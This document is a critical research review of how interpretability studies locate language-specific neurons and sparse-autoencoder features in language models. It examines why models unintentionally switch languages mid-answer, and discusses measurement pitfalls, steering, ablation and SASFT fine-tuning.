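*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compares three ways of choosing transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The first uses activation value, the second uses activation frequency, and the third uses a language model's written annotations of what each feature seems to respond to. The researchers tested the chosen features on two new benchmarks covering seven languages.

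All three methods could change the language of the output, and selection by frequency worked best overall. Selection by annotation had the advantage of giving each chosen feature an explicit language label. The frequency result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that neurons' activation rates separated languages better than their average values did. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also relies on frequency, applying LAPE to sparse-autoencoder features and keeping only those that are often active.

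The three methods can all steer a model successfully without agreeing on which features belong to a language. If a model has several features that favour Chinese words, steering with either of two lists that share no features could make it write Chinese. In the paper's cautious wording, the knock-out analysis suggests "representation divergence", which probably means that the models represent language control in more than one way and that no single list of features captures all of it.

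Deng and colleagues found a more specific sign of redundancy. In some layers, removing the top two French features together damaged the prediction of French text more than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, which suggests that one feature may partly make up for the loss of the other. For Spanish and Japanese text, the damage from removing both French features was about equal to that sum.

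The best features for steering may also not be the most monolingual ones. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that steering works well at depths where language-specific signals coexist with structure shared across languages. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, steering Gemma-3-12B-it at layer 6 raised scores on a multilingual reasoning test by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 at the final layer. A method that finds better features for steering therefore does not necessarily give a better count of monolingual units.

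### The same units under different rules

The table shows the activation rates of four invented units in three languages, and how two rules that researchers have used would assign those units to languages. The first rule is the 51.5% floor from LLaMA-2 70B. The second assigns a unit to every language in which its rate is at least 80% of its highest rate.

| Unit | Rate in Thai, Chinese, Spanish | Entropy | Languages under the 51.5% floor | Languages under the 80% rule |
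|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 5%, 5% | 0.64 | None | Thai |
| B | 60%, 55%, 5% | 0.84 | Thai and Chinese | Thai and Chinese |
| C | 60%, 45%, 5% | 0.84 | Thai | Thai |
| D | 90%, 60%, 10% | 0.86 | Thai and Chinese | Thai |

Under the floor, one unit in four counts as monolingual, compared with three in four under the 80% rule. Entropy does not resolve this disagreement. Units B and C have the same entropy, but under both rules B is shared and C is monolingual. Unit A has the lowest entropy of all, yet the floor excludes it.

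The usual LAPE procedure also fixes the size of the selection in advance, keeping the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons however the model organises its languages. When Tang and colleagues tried cut-offs of up to 10% for French, removing the selected neurons still harmed French far more than most other languages, so there is no obvious reason to choose 1%.

The choice of languages matters as much. Suppose a study adds Lao, which is closely related to Thai, and finds that unit A is active on 40% of Lao tokens. The unit's entropy rises to 1.04, and the 80% rule now assigns it to both Thai and Lao, even though the model hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues' seven languages include Spanish but not Portuguese, so some of their Spanish neurons may also be Portuguese neurons.

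The number of neurons assigned to each language differs even when the same rule is used for all of them. LLaMA-2 70B had 836 English neurons but between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English in every model it examined, and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models. It attributes the low English counts to training mostly on English, which spreads English over broadly used neurons. So a low count does not necessarily mean that a model is weak in a language.

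Counting neurons also gives different results from counting features. A neuron that responds to both Thai text and English punctuation counts as shared, whereas a sparse autoencoder might split these responses into two features, one of them monolingual. But the filters for features can exclude good candidates. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which used the 80% rule, required a feature to be active in at least 98% of the examples and on at least 10% of the tokens in some language. A feature that responds only to the Thai word for refrigerator would be perfectly monolingual but would fail both conditions.

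The number of selected neurons also varies by layer. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer contained about 7,000 of them, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Comparing proportions of monolingual units is informative only if the threshold, languages, kind of unit and layers are the same.

### Language or script?

A unit that is active on Chinese text and inactive on Thai text may respond to the Chinese language or to Chinese characters. To separate these possibilities, Verma and colleagues converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean into the Latin alphabet, once with accent marks ("hindī") and once without ("hindi"). They then selected language units again for each version, using LAPE for neurons and its counterpart for features.

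The researchers compared sets of units using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Between the original and romanised versions of a language, it was typically below 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. The units for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with those for English. Even removing the accent marks changed many of the units. Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet, had a higher overlap between its two versions.

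Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which slightly overstates their separation at the upper end of this range. Two sets of 100 units share about 46 units at a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 and about 18 at 0.1.

The larger models in the study, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, translated romanised text fairly well, yet their units still differed between scripts. The difference therefore cannot be due only to small models failing to understand romanised Hindi. Different input tokens do not fully explain it either, because the overlap also stayed low in the middle layers. The selection procedure may account for part of it. The researchers reran the procedure with all the texts romanised, which changed how active units were on each language relative to the others. A Hindi unit could drop out because it had become more active on romanised Russian, even if its response to Hindi had not changed.

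Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the selection much less. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, the overlap between the units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Shuffling preserves script and vocabulary but destroys word order, so most of these units do not seem to depend on grammar. Among the sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was somewhat lower for several languages written in the Latin alphabet. These languages share a script, so the features that distinguish them may depend more on which words occur together.

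The script-bound units do affect the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, Verma and colleagues took the neurons selected for Hindi only in its native script and set their activity to its average on English text. The model began to write fluent English. Doing the same with the neurons selected in both scripts had little effect. In another experiment, they zeroed the neurons that were still selected after shuffling, and the model mixed scripts within words and changed language abruptly. As with strong steering, these interventions do not show what usually causes a switch.

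For Thai and Chinese, a "Chinese" unit may therefore be a unit for Chinese characters. That would fit the overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to the characters the two languages share. Such a unit could still help produce 冰箱 in a Thai answer, since the switch also changes the script. But its activity would not prove that a whole Chinese circuit, with Chinese grammar and vocabulary, had become stronger. Researchers usually rely on script to detect switches too, so a close match between the unit and the detected switches could reflect characters alone. They could test this by checking whether the unit also responds to "bingxiang", the same word in Latin letters.

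The opposite error can occur with Spanish and French, because a unit for the Latin alphabet is active in both and so counts as shared, even if the model otherwise processes the two languages separately. Script could also explain part of the result of the noun experiment, in which a Spanish sentence affected French nouns more than Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the similarity between Spanish and French may be the reason, but the two languages also share an alphabet that Korean does not use. Verma and colleagues did not romanise Thai or French, so both of these readings extrapolate from their result.

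Steering experiments give mixed evidence on whether models treat language pairs that share a script differently from pairs that don't. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Spanish worked best in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while steering between scripts showed a different pattern. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where steering in early layers worked for both Spanish and Chinese. If monolingual units mostly track script, counting them will tend to make Thai and Chinese look more separate than they are, and make Spanish and French look as if they share more than they do.

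## Does a stable proportion of monolingual units rule out interference?

Counting monolingual units appears to be a simple test of interference. If shared units carry the wrong language into an answer, more of them should be active when a model switches languages, and the proportion of monolingual units should fall. According to the argument against interference, this proportion is about the same in answers that switch as in those that don't, so the cause must be competition instead.

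The figures behind this finding are unverified, as are the models, languages and sample sizes used. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies the same error, and its public summary describes small groups of neurons that help a model keep track of the intended language. However, the summary doesn't give the proportion of monolingual units for any group of answers, so the stable proportion is a supposition for now. Even if the proportion is stable, that rules out interference only if interference would have lowered it and the measurement would have detected the drop.

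### Would interference lower the proportion?

Interference in training would not necessarily change the proportion of monolingual units between answers that switch languages and answers that don't, because its damage is present in every answer the model writes. Suppose this interference has weakened a model's Thai. Monolingual units could make up 20% of the active units both in Thai answers that switch and in those that don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the interference.

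The premise is more plausible for interference in an answer, where a shared unit favours the wrong word at a particular moment. But a single unit may be enough to interfere. In the earlier arithmetic, one shared unit raised the probability of a switch from 4.7% to 26.9%. If that unit joined 1,000 active units, 200 of them monolingual, the monolingual proportion would fall from 20% to 200/1,001, or 19.98%. If the unit was already active and only became stronger, the proportion would not change.

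Switching the output language of a real model may take more than one unit, but probably not hundreds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that a small set of language features could change it. The language of an answer can therefore depend on a small part of the model, whereas the proportion of monolingual units counts every active unit equally. Because the paper's result concerns language features, it does not show how many shared units interference would need.

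### Changes that leave the proportion at 20%

The table shows three invented changes to a Thai answer with 1,000 active units. In the last row, active units are assumed to have a strength of 1, or 2 if their strength doubles.

| | Ordinary Thai answer | Chinese units replace Thai units | More shared and Chinese units | Shared units double in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Thai units | 150 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
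| Active Chinese units | 50 | 110 | 70 | 50 |
| Active shared units | 800 | 800 | 880 | 800 |
| Monolingual proportion | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared units' part of total activity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 89% |

When Chinese units replace Thai units, Thai goes from having 100 more units than Chinese to having 20 fewer. We would expect this reversal if the languages compete, but it doesn't show up in the proportion of monolingual units. Showing that the languages compete therefore requires separate counts for Thai and Chinese. Even those counts would not rule out interference, because a shared unit in an earlier layer could have activated the additional Chinese units.

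The next column shows how that could happen without changing the proportion. Another 80 shared units become active and activate 20 Chinese ones, so 220 of 1,100 units are monolingual. The number of active shared units has risen by a tenth, as it should under interference according to the argument, but the proportion is still 20% because the number of active Chinese units has also risen.

In the last column, the same units are active as before, but the shared ones are twice as strong. Their part of the total activity rises from 80% (800/1,000) to 89% (1,600/1,800). A method that records only whether a unit is active would give the same result for both answers.

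Interference in human speech is often a change of degree like this. Yanuka and colleagues cite studies of voice onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant such as *t* and the start of the vocal cords' vibration. Near a language switch, bilingual speakers' voice onset times shift towards those of the other language by about 28 milliseconds in a laboratory task and by 2 to 6 milliseconds in ordinary conversation. The speakers still produce the right consonants, so counting the consonants would not reveal the interference.

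The mix of shared units can also change while their total stays the same. Some units are shared by Thai and English, and others by Thai and Chinese. If 100 Thai-English units became inactive and 100 Thai-Chinese units became active, there would still be 800 shared units, but they might support Chinese words much more strongly.

### Averaging over whole answers

Suppose interference lowers the proportion of monolingual units from 20% to 0% at the token where the model chooses 冰箱. If the answer has 200 tokens and the other 199 are unaffected, the average falls by 20/200, or 0.1 percentage points. If the disturbance lasts for ten tokens, the average falls by 1 point.

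Averaging over layers weakens the signal further. Tamo gave models multiple-choice questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese and compared their internal states with those for the same questions in English. The states became similar in the early layers, stayed similar in the middle and diverged again in the final layers. If interference affects only the last 4 of 32 layers, and each layer has the same number of active units, a 20-point fall in those layers at one token becomes 2.5 points when averaged over all layers, and about 0.01 points when also averaged over the 200-token answer.

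A typical comparison could not detect changes this small. Suppose that researchers measure 100 answers that switch and 100 that don't, and that the proportion varies between answers with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is

√(5²/100 + 5²/100) ≈ 0.71 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 1.4 points, on either side of the observed difference. If the two observed averages are identical, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. A true fall of 0.1 points is well within that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 39,000 answers in each group. If 0.5% of answers switch, they would have to generate nearly 8 million answers to get 39,000 that do.

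Finding no significant difference thus doesn't show that the groups are equal. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the data would not be surprising, the true difference could be zero, but it could also be any other value in the interval. With only ten answers in each group, the interval would extend more than 4 points either way, and the researchers would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so failing to find one is not in itself evidence that the proportion is stable.

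### The best case for the argument

A defender could reply that several of these objections depend on coincidences. Chinese has to gain exactly as many units as Thai loses, or the additional Chinese units have to balance the additional shared ones. Such a coincidence could happen for one pair of languages, but it would be hard to believe if the proportion stayed level across many pairs, several models and different definitions of a monolingual unit.

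Anything that increases the input to hundreds of shared units should also push some inactive ones over their threshold. If 200 of 1,000 active units are monolingual and another 100 shared units become active, the monolingual proportion falls from 20% to 18.2% (200/1,100). If a precise measurement at the switch point still gave 20%, a broad increase in the strength of shared activity would therefore be unlikely.

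These replies have some force, but a stable proportion would still be evidence against one form of interference, in which many shared units become active in place of Thai ones and stay active for a long stretch. Suppose that during the last 50 tokens of a 200-token answer, 200 more shared units are active than usual and 50 fewer Thai units. The proportion during those tokens falls from 20% to 13% (150/1,150), which lowers the average for the whole answer by about 1.7 points. A comparison of 100 answers with 100 others would probably detect a difference of that size. If there were no such difference, broad and lasting interference would be less likely.

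The same result would also count against competition with meaning in its simplest form, so it would not single out interference.

The replies don't rule out interference that is brief, confined to a few layers or caused by a few units, because it could go unnoticed without a coincidence. How strongly the finding favors competition depends on how likely a stable proportion would be under each explanation. Suppose interference and competition seem equally likely at first, and competition would produce a stable proportion 90% of the time. If interference would produce one only 30% of the time, the finding raises the probability of competition from 50% to 75%. But if interference would produce one 85% of the time, because the method averages over whole answers, the probability rises only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic on averages suggests something closer to the second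 case.

### What happens when researchers control the mixture

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* is a useful comparison because the researchers controlled how much of a second language was in the model's input. They took French and Chinese sentences from a collection of translations and replaced a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean ones. In one example, a Chinese sentence about the World Bank, only the bank's name was changed to English.

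Three models translated the mixed text into English. Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced collection of languages, Llama 3.1-8B was trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B was an earlier Llama model adapted for Chinese. For each kind of text, the researchers recorded which neurons were active and kept the most frequently active ones until these accounted for 90% of all activations. They then removed the neurons that all the languages shared and compared the remaining sets using Jaccard similarity. Five added languages and three mixing rates gave 15 sets for French and 15 for Chinese, with 105 pairs to compare within each group.

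The overlap between sets fell as the mixing rate rose for text based on Chinese, but stayed about the same at every rate for text based on French. The study describes these trends without giving the overlap at each rate, so their size is unclear.

The French result is close to a counterexample to the stable-proportion argument. The second language's share of the words rose from a quarter to three quarters, yet a summary of which neurons were active hardly changed. A researcher who saw only that summary might have concluded that the second language made no difference. The Chinese result shows that this conclusion would not hold for another base language, and that averaging results across languages could hide a real change.

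Overlap, however, measures whether two kinds of text activate the same neurons, which is different from the proportion of monolingual units. The researchers also removed the neurons common to all languages, and so left out many of the shared units that matter most for interference. They recorded only whether a neuron was active, which they acknowledge may hide subtler patterns. As in the invented example, this method would have missed a doubling in strength.

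A second analysis in the study used activation strength instead of frequency, and one of the findings reversed. In the frequency analysis, sets based on French overlapped slightly more than sets based on Chinese. For the strength analysis, the researchers selected the 1,000 neurons in Aya-23-8B for each language pair whose average strength best distinguished that pair's mixed text from other text. Pairs based on Chinese shared about 332 of these neurons on average, compared with 138 for pairs based on French. The two analyses also selected neurons for different purposes, so the use of strength may not fully explain the reversal. But if the choice of method can change which language shows more overlap, it could also determine whether a monolingual proportion looks stable.

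Treating "no significant difference" as equality is a mistake, and so is assuming that a significant difference is large. In the frequency analysis, the difference between French and Chinese was highly significant in all three models, with p-values below one in a billion, but it averaged only 0.005 in Aya-23-8B, 0.004 in Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B and 0.003 in Llama 3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test compared the two languages across 32 layers, and a tiny difference can produce a very low p-value if it goes the same way in nearly every layer. Researchers therefore need to report the size of a difference and its uncertainty, whether or not it is significant.

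It is unclear how far the study applies to unintended code-switching. Replacing words one at a time produced ungrammatical sentences. A check of the half-mixed text also found that about 5% to 9% of words were mistranslated in the four language pairs for which the study gives rates. The models' translations got worse as the mixing rate rose. Some of the change in the neurons may therefore reflect strange sentences rather than the mixture of languages. The researchers acknowledge a related problem with the strength analysis. It selected neurons that distinguish mixed from unmixed text, so it found "code-mixing neurons" rather than purely language neurons.

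More importantly, the models read mixed text but were supposed to write only English. The researchers did not study mixed output because it is hard to control how much a model mixes languages in its own writing. In a separate word translation experiment in the same study, they estimated the probability of words in 13 languages at each layer. The output language significantly affected these probabilities for 12 of the languages, and the input language for only 7. Results for text that a model reads may therefore be a poor guide to text that it writes.

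When Aya-23-8B translated from English to Chinese in that experiment, Japanese words became more probable in layers 20 to 27. Signs of an unrequested language can therefore be part of this model's normal processing. A study of switching needs to compare answers that switch with answers that don't, because such signs before a switch would be weak evidence of interference unless they were stronger or more frequent than in ordinary answers.

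### A better test

A more informative test would compare answers to the same prompt. Deng and colleagues used eight answers per prompt, so a prompt that led to one switch would usually also have answers that stayed in Thai. If 0.5% of answers switched language, their 27,568 answers per model would include about 138 switches, and researchers could pair each with an answer that stayed in Thai.

Without such pairs, the prompts could cause a difference or conceal one. Tamo found that the final layers normally shift towards the language of the prompt, but that mixed-language prompts disrupted this shift, especially in Qwen. If the answers that switched languages came from prompts containing foreign words more often than the answers that didn't switch, the two groups would have differed before the model wrote anything.

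The paired answers should use different wording to reach the same point, such as where each needs a word for refrigerator. If the text up to that point is identical, the model's internal state is identical too, so only the random choice of the next token differs and there is no internal difference to compare.

Researchers should then measure the token just before the switch, where the model gives 冰箱 its score but has not yet read any Chinese in its own answer. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* (2025), the paper behind Nie's talk, notes that what happens inside models leading up to such points was largely unexplored. A few earlier tokens are also worth measuring, since *SASFT* found changes in the Chinese feature before the switch. Single-token measurements vary more than averages, but they don't dilute the effect. Even with a standard deviation of 15 points,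 100 answers in each group would give an interval of about 4 points either way, so a 20-point fall would be obvious.

The next step is to weight each unit by what it contributes to the choice of word. For a unit u, the weight is

w(u) = contribution to the logit of 冰箱 − contribution to the logit of the Thai word

A positive weight means the unit favours the Chinese word. A unit that raises both logits equally has a weight of zero, however strong it is. Researchers can add up the weights for Thai, Chinese and shared units separately and compare the totals in the paired answers.

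Suppose the Chinese word's logit is 3 below the Thai word's in the ordinary answer and 1 above it in the answer that switches, a change of 4. If shared units account for 2.6 of this change, Chinese units for 1.0 and Thai units for 0.4, most of the direct cause is interference, even if 200 of 1,000 active units are monolingual in both answers. If Chinese units instead account for 3.5 and shared units for almost nothing, competition better explains the last step. These amounts are safer to report than percentages, because if shared units contributed 6 and Chinese units −2, the shared units would account for 150% of the change.

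The result will also depend on which units count as shared. Researchers could repeat the analysis with lists from each of the three selection methods in *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models*. If shared units appear important with only one method, the finding may be due more to how the units were selected than to how the model works.

To claim that the shared units' contribution did not change, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest change they would consider too small to matter. They should set it before they see the data, because afterwards they could easily choose one that the result satisfies. A margin of 0.25 in the logit gap would be reasonable here. If the Chinese word's logit starts 3 below the Thai word's, a change of 0.25 raises the Chinese word's probability from 4.7% to only 6.0%.

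In the usual equivalence test, the change counts as negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin, here between −0.25 and 0.25. If the change in the shared units' contribution varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and the true average change is zero, 138 pairs give about an 80% chance of passing the test. So an experiment the size of Deng and colleagues' might be large enough for one model, provided that the model's switching rate is near 0.5% and nearly every switch has a suitable partner.

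Researchers could also check directly whether the original measure can detect interference. They would strengthen a shared unit in ordinary Thai answers, in small steps, until the model began to write Chinese words, and record the monolingual proportion at each step. The cause of the switch would then be known. If the proportion stayed at 20%, a stable proportion in answers that switch spontaneously would not be evidence against this kind of interference.

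## What changes inside a model just before it switches?

Two groups have examined the tokens just before a switch. Deng and colleagues tracked the Chinese feature in answers that switched to Chinese. Nie's group traced which words became probable, layer by layer, before answers switched to English. Each group then altered the units it suspected of causing the switches, and the models switched less often.

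### The Chinese feature rises

Deng and colleagues first measured how often chat versions of their five models wrote Chinese when nothing called for it, using 34,996 prompts in Arabic, Thai, English, French, Vietnamese and Portuguese. Chinese appeared in at most a few per cent of the answers in any language, and most often in the Thai and Arabic ones. The later experiments left out the languages with the lowest rates, so their figures overstate how often these models switch in general.

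The researchers then aligned all the answers that had switched language by their switch points. They averaged the pre-activation of the Chinese feature, chosen by its monolinguality score, from five tokens before the switch to two tokens after it. In all five models, the average rose before the switch and was higher at the last token before it than at earlier ones. *Qwen-Scope*, which describes the same analysis, adds that the value peaked at the switch point. The model is already reading Chinese by then, so only the earlier values could help explain the switch.

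The average can rise gradually even if the feature jumps abruptly in every answer. For example, the feature might jump from 0 to 4 three tokens before the switch in half of the answers and one token before it in the other half. The average would then be 0 four tokens before the switch, 2 at the next two tokens, and 4 at the last token before the switch.

The curve also covers only answers that switched, so it doesn't show how often the feature rises without a switch. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers switch, and the feature rises before every switch. If it also rises in 2% of the other 9,950 answers, there are 199 rises with no switch, and only 50 of the 249 rises, or about 20%, come before a switch. Deng and colleagues write only that a high value "may indicate" an upcoming switch.

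A smaller uncertainty is which direction counts as the Chinese feature. Deng and colleagues compared the top-ranked feature from several Gemma autoencoders of different sizes and sparsities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They report that the similarities typically exceed 0.85, but some Chinese pairs were as low as 0.65 in layer 19 and 0.53 in layer 23. The lowest Korean values in those layers were 0.85 and 0.90. The Chinese curve might therefore look somewhat different with another autoencoder.

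### Subtracting the Chinese direction

The ablation by Deng and colleagues subtracts λd, a multiple of the Chinese feature's direction d, from the final layer's residual stream at the last token before the switch. After the final layer, only the conversion to logits remains. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token's logit is the product of the residual stream with a fixed vector u for that token, so the subtraction changes the logit by

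−λ (d · u)

If d · u is 0.5 for 冰箱 and 0 for the Thai word, then setting λ = 4 lowers the Chinese word's logit by 2 and leaves the Thai word's unchanged. A larger λ lowers the Chinese logit further, which would explain why switching fell more as λ grew. The English direction, used as the control, presumably contributes little to the logits of Chinese tokens.

Deng and colleagues raised λ to about 15 in the Llama and Qwen models and to about 200 in the Gemma models, whose features take much larger values. They plotted the results without giving exact figures, but judging by the charts, more than half of the switches remained under the strongest subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, while most disappeared in Qwen3-8B. The final-layer direction therefore influences switches into Chinese in these models, but removing it at one token is often not enough to prevent them.

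### Training a model to keep the feature low

Subtracting a direction every time a model writes is cumbersome, and large subtractions can damage its other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore developed SASFT, a form of fine-tuning that teaches the model to keep the unintended language's features low by itself. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

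L = L_prediction + w × L_reduce

L_prediction measures how badly the model predicts the example answers, and w sets the weight of the penalty. For switches into Chinese, L_reduce is the average, over tokens of text in other languages, of

Σ ReLU(f(x) − α)

The sum runs over the chosen Chinese features. f(x) is a feature's pre-activation at the token, and α is its average pre-activation on text in the token's language. Only values above the average add to the penalty. If a Chinese feature averages −3 on Thai text, a Thai token with a value of −1 adds 2 to the penalty, and one with a value of −5 adds nothing.

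With a threshold of zero, neither of those tokens would add anything. Deng and colleagues also tried this, and in most settings it did worse than using the averages. In one such setting, Gemma-2-2B switched to Russian in 0.57% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.90% with a threshold of zero and 0.22% with the averages.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned base models, which have had no chat training. So the models that SASFT repaired were not quite the ones in which they had seen the feature rise. For each unintended language, they built two training sets, of about 210,000 and 110,000 examples, mostly in English and that language. They applied the penalty to the two highest-ranked features in each of the last two layers.

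The table shows how much the code-switching ratio fell compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The first figure in each cell is for the larger training set and the second is for the smaller one.

| Model | Switches into Chinese | Switches into Russian | Switches into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43%, 53% | 61%, 62% | 79%, 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47%, 58% | 94%, 79% | 84%, 53% |
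| Llama-3.1-8B | 76%, 34% | 59%, 72% | 19%, 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72%, 55% | 85%, 87% | 100%, 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31%, 26% | 56%, 59% | 83%, 80% |

SASFT lowered the ratio in all 30 settings and more than halved it in 23, so the abstract's claim that the reduction is "consistently" above 50% is too strong. This is particularly true for Chinese, where only five of the ten settings reached that level. In Qwen3-8B with the larger set, switches into Chinese fell only from 0.96% of answers to 0.66%.

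The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists one case of complete elimination, although the introduction still mentions "several scenarios". The main results contain only one, for Qwen3-1.7B and Korean, where the ratio fell from 0.36% to 0.00%, or from about 117 switches in 32,448 answers to at most one. Other large percentage reductions are based on few cases. The 79% reduction for Gemma-2-9B and Russian was a drop from roughly 14 switches to about three in 27,568 answers.

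When Deng and colleagues penalised a single layer, the effect was generally weaker for layers further from the output. Penalising several consecutive layers, starting from the last, gave better and steadier results.

They also tested the models on knowledge, reasoning, programming, translation and following instructions. After training on the smaller Chinese set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.1 points higher with SASFT than with ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 4.1 points higher on HumanEval, a test of programming. Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points lower on MMLU and 2.4 points higher on HumanEval. Most differences were about this size or smaller, but SASFT sometimes lowered translation scores by more. After training on the larger Russian set, Gemma-2-9B scored 22.9 on translation with SASFT, compared with 30.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

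### Does *Qwen-Scope* confirm the result?

*Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) presents the same rise before the switch, the same ablation and the same training method, but it is not an independent replication. Three of the SASFT researchers, Deng, Wan and Yang, are among its core contributors, and its switching ratios for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B are ones they had already reported.

Its main contribution is a set of sparse autoencoders, which the Qwen team released for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Other researchers can now use them to look for the same pattern in models the original study did not cover.

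*Qwen-Scope* also describes one case in which a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how strongly they responded to that answer and found a highly active Chinese feature. When they suppressed it, the model answered only in English. But Chinese text in an answer will activate a Chinese feature whatever caused the switch, so the ranking by itself is weak evidence about the cause.

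*Qwen-Scope* also reports a stronger experiment on a different error, in which a model repeats itself endlessly. In a comparison of repetitive and normal answers, the repetition features stayed near zero in the normal ones. Suppressing these features reduced repetition, and strengthening them in normal answers caused it. For code-switching, *Qwen-Scope* reports only the suppression. Strengthening the Chinese feature in ordinary Thai answers, to the values it reaches before real switches, would show whether a rise of that size is enough to produce Chinese.

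The repetition features were also active in harmless cases, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question, so the team decided not to suppress them in training. A Chinese feature could also have harmless uses in Thai answers, such as when the subject is a Chinese city. Comparing answers that switched with answers that stayed in Thai would reveal these uses.

### When a model stays in English

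Nie studied a much more frequent error. Llama3-8B learned mostly from English text and often answers in English when the prompt is in another language. Nie tested it on the Language Confusion Benchmark with prompts in 15 languages, each calling for an answer in the language of the prompt. On average, 36.5% of its answers were in the right language on every line. The figure was 99.5% for English but 19% for German and 8% for Hindi. A version of the model with further training on multilingual conversations averaged 96.8%.

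In the first experiment, Nie found the switch point in each faulty answer, replaced the token there with the corresponding token from the multilingual version, and let Llama3-8B continue. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. In German it rose from 19% to 60%, and in Hindi from 8% to 37%.

Replacing one token was often enough to keep the rest of the answer in the right language. In those cases, Llama3-8B could write the language and had failed only to start or stay in it, which counts against the idea that training had left its German or Hindi too weak. But a German token is also new evidence about which language to write, so the replacement may have helped by strengthening German as well as by removing an English word.

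Nie then used TunedLens to see which layers the error arises in. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, Nie took the ten most probable tokens after each layer and counted how many were in English and how many in the target language. In faulty answers, Nie made these counts at the last token before the switch.

English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both correct and faulty answers. In correct answers, target-language tokens rose steeply in the last few layers and overtook English. In faulty answers, English stayed ahead or even gained. Nie concludes that the failure lies in the final layers, where the model normally converts its English-leaning internal representation into the target language.

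Deng and colleagues found that the unintended language became stronger from one token to the next, whereas in Llama3-8B, English was already the strongest language within the layers and the model failed to replace it. A Thai answer that slips into Chinese and a German answer that slips into English may therefore go wrong in different ways, though neither study tested the other's error.

### Editing one hundred neurons

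To find the neurons responsible, Nie scored each one by how much it raised the log-probability of the wrong token at the last position before the switch. Llama3-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. The 300 highest-scoring neurons in each faulty answer were concentrated in the final layers.

The scoring method accounts for some of that concentration. It measures how a neuron's contribution changes the token's probability when added to the residual stream at that layer, but not the contribution's effects through later layers. A neuron in layer 10 that activates English neurons in layer 31 would get a low score, although the English word might depend on it. The TunedLens readings separately support a late failure. They show where English keeps its lead, but they don't identify the earlier components that produced it either.

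Nie compared three ways of choosing which 100 neurons to set to zero for each language. The table shows the average share of lines in the right language across the 14 languages other than English.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often among the 300 highest-scoring | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total scores | 67.1% |
| Those whose scores fell most after multilingual training | 77.8% |

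Nie found that removing the neurons that appeared most regularly at switches made no difference. Many of them probably do general work that the model needs for any answer. A neuron's consistent importance to the wrong token is therefore a poor guide to whether to remove it. The best list of neurons to remove drew on a comparison with a model that rarely makes the error.

Results differed widely between languages. With the best list, Chinese rose from 24.0% to 89.4%, but Korean only from 23.5% to 40.3%. By this measure, the edited model came within five points of the multilingual version only in Chinese, Portuguese and Italian, although Nie describes the two as comparable for most languages.

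The edit reduced average accuracy only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.2% on a sentiment test and from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Individual languages changed more on XNLI, with Vietnamese falling from 46% to 37% and Turkish rising from 46% to 52%. When Nie chose neurons with one set of prompts and tested them on another, about 74% of lines were in the right language, compared with 40% before the edit. The neurons were therefore not specific to the prompts used to find them.

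None of this shows whether the 100 neurons are English neurons or shared ones. Multilingual training could have reduced the influence of either kind. Researchers could sort the neurons with LAPE, the measure based on activation rates, and check whether the same ones appear in the lists for different languages. A neuron on both the Arabic and the Korean list might be an English neuron that interferes whatever the language, or a shared neuron that makes English words more likely.

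### Does the target language weaken?

Before a model switches from Thai to Chinese, its Thai features should hold steady if the languages compete and fall if language control weakens. If they rise along with the Chinese features, that would suggest a common cause. Deng and colleagues plotted only the Chinese feature, and *Qwen-Scope* does the same, so we can't tell from their data which of these happens.

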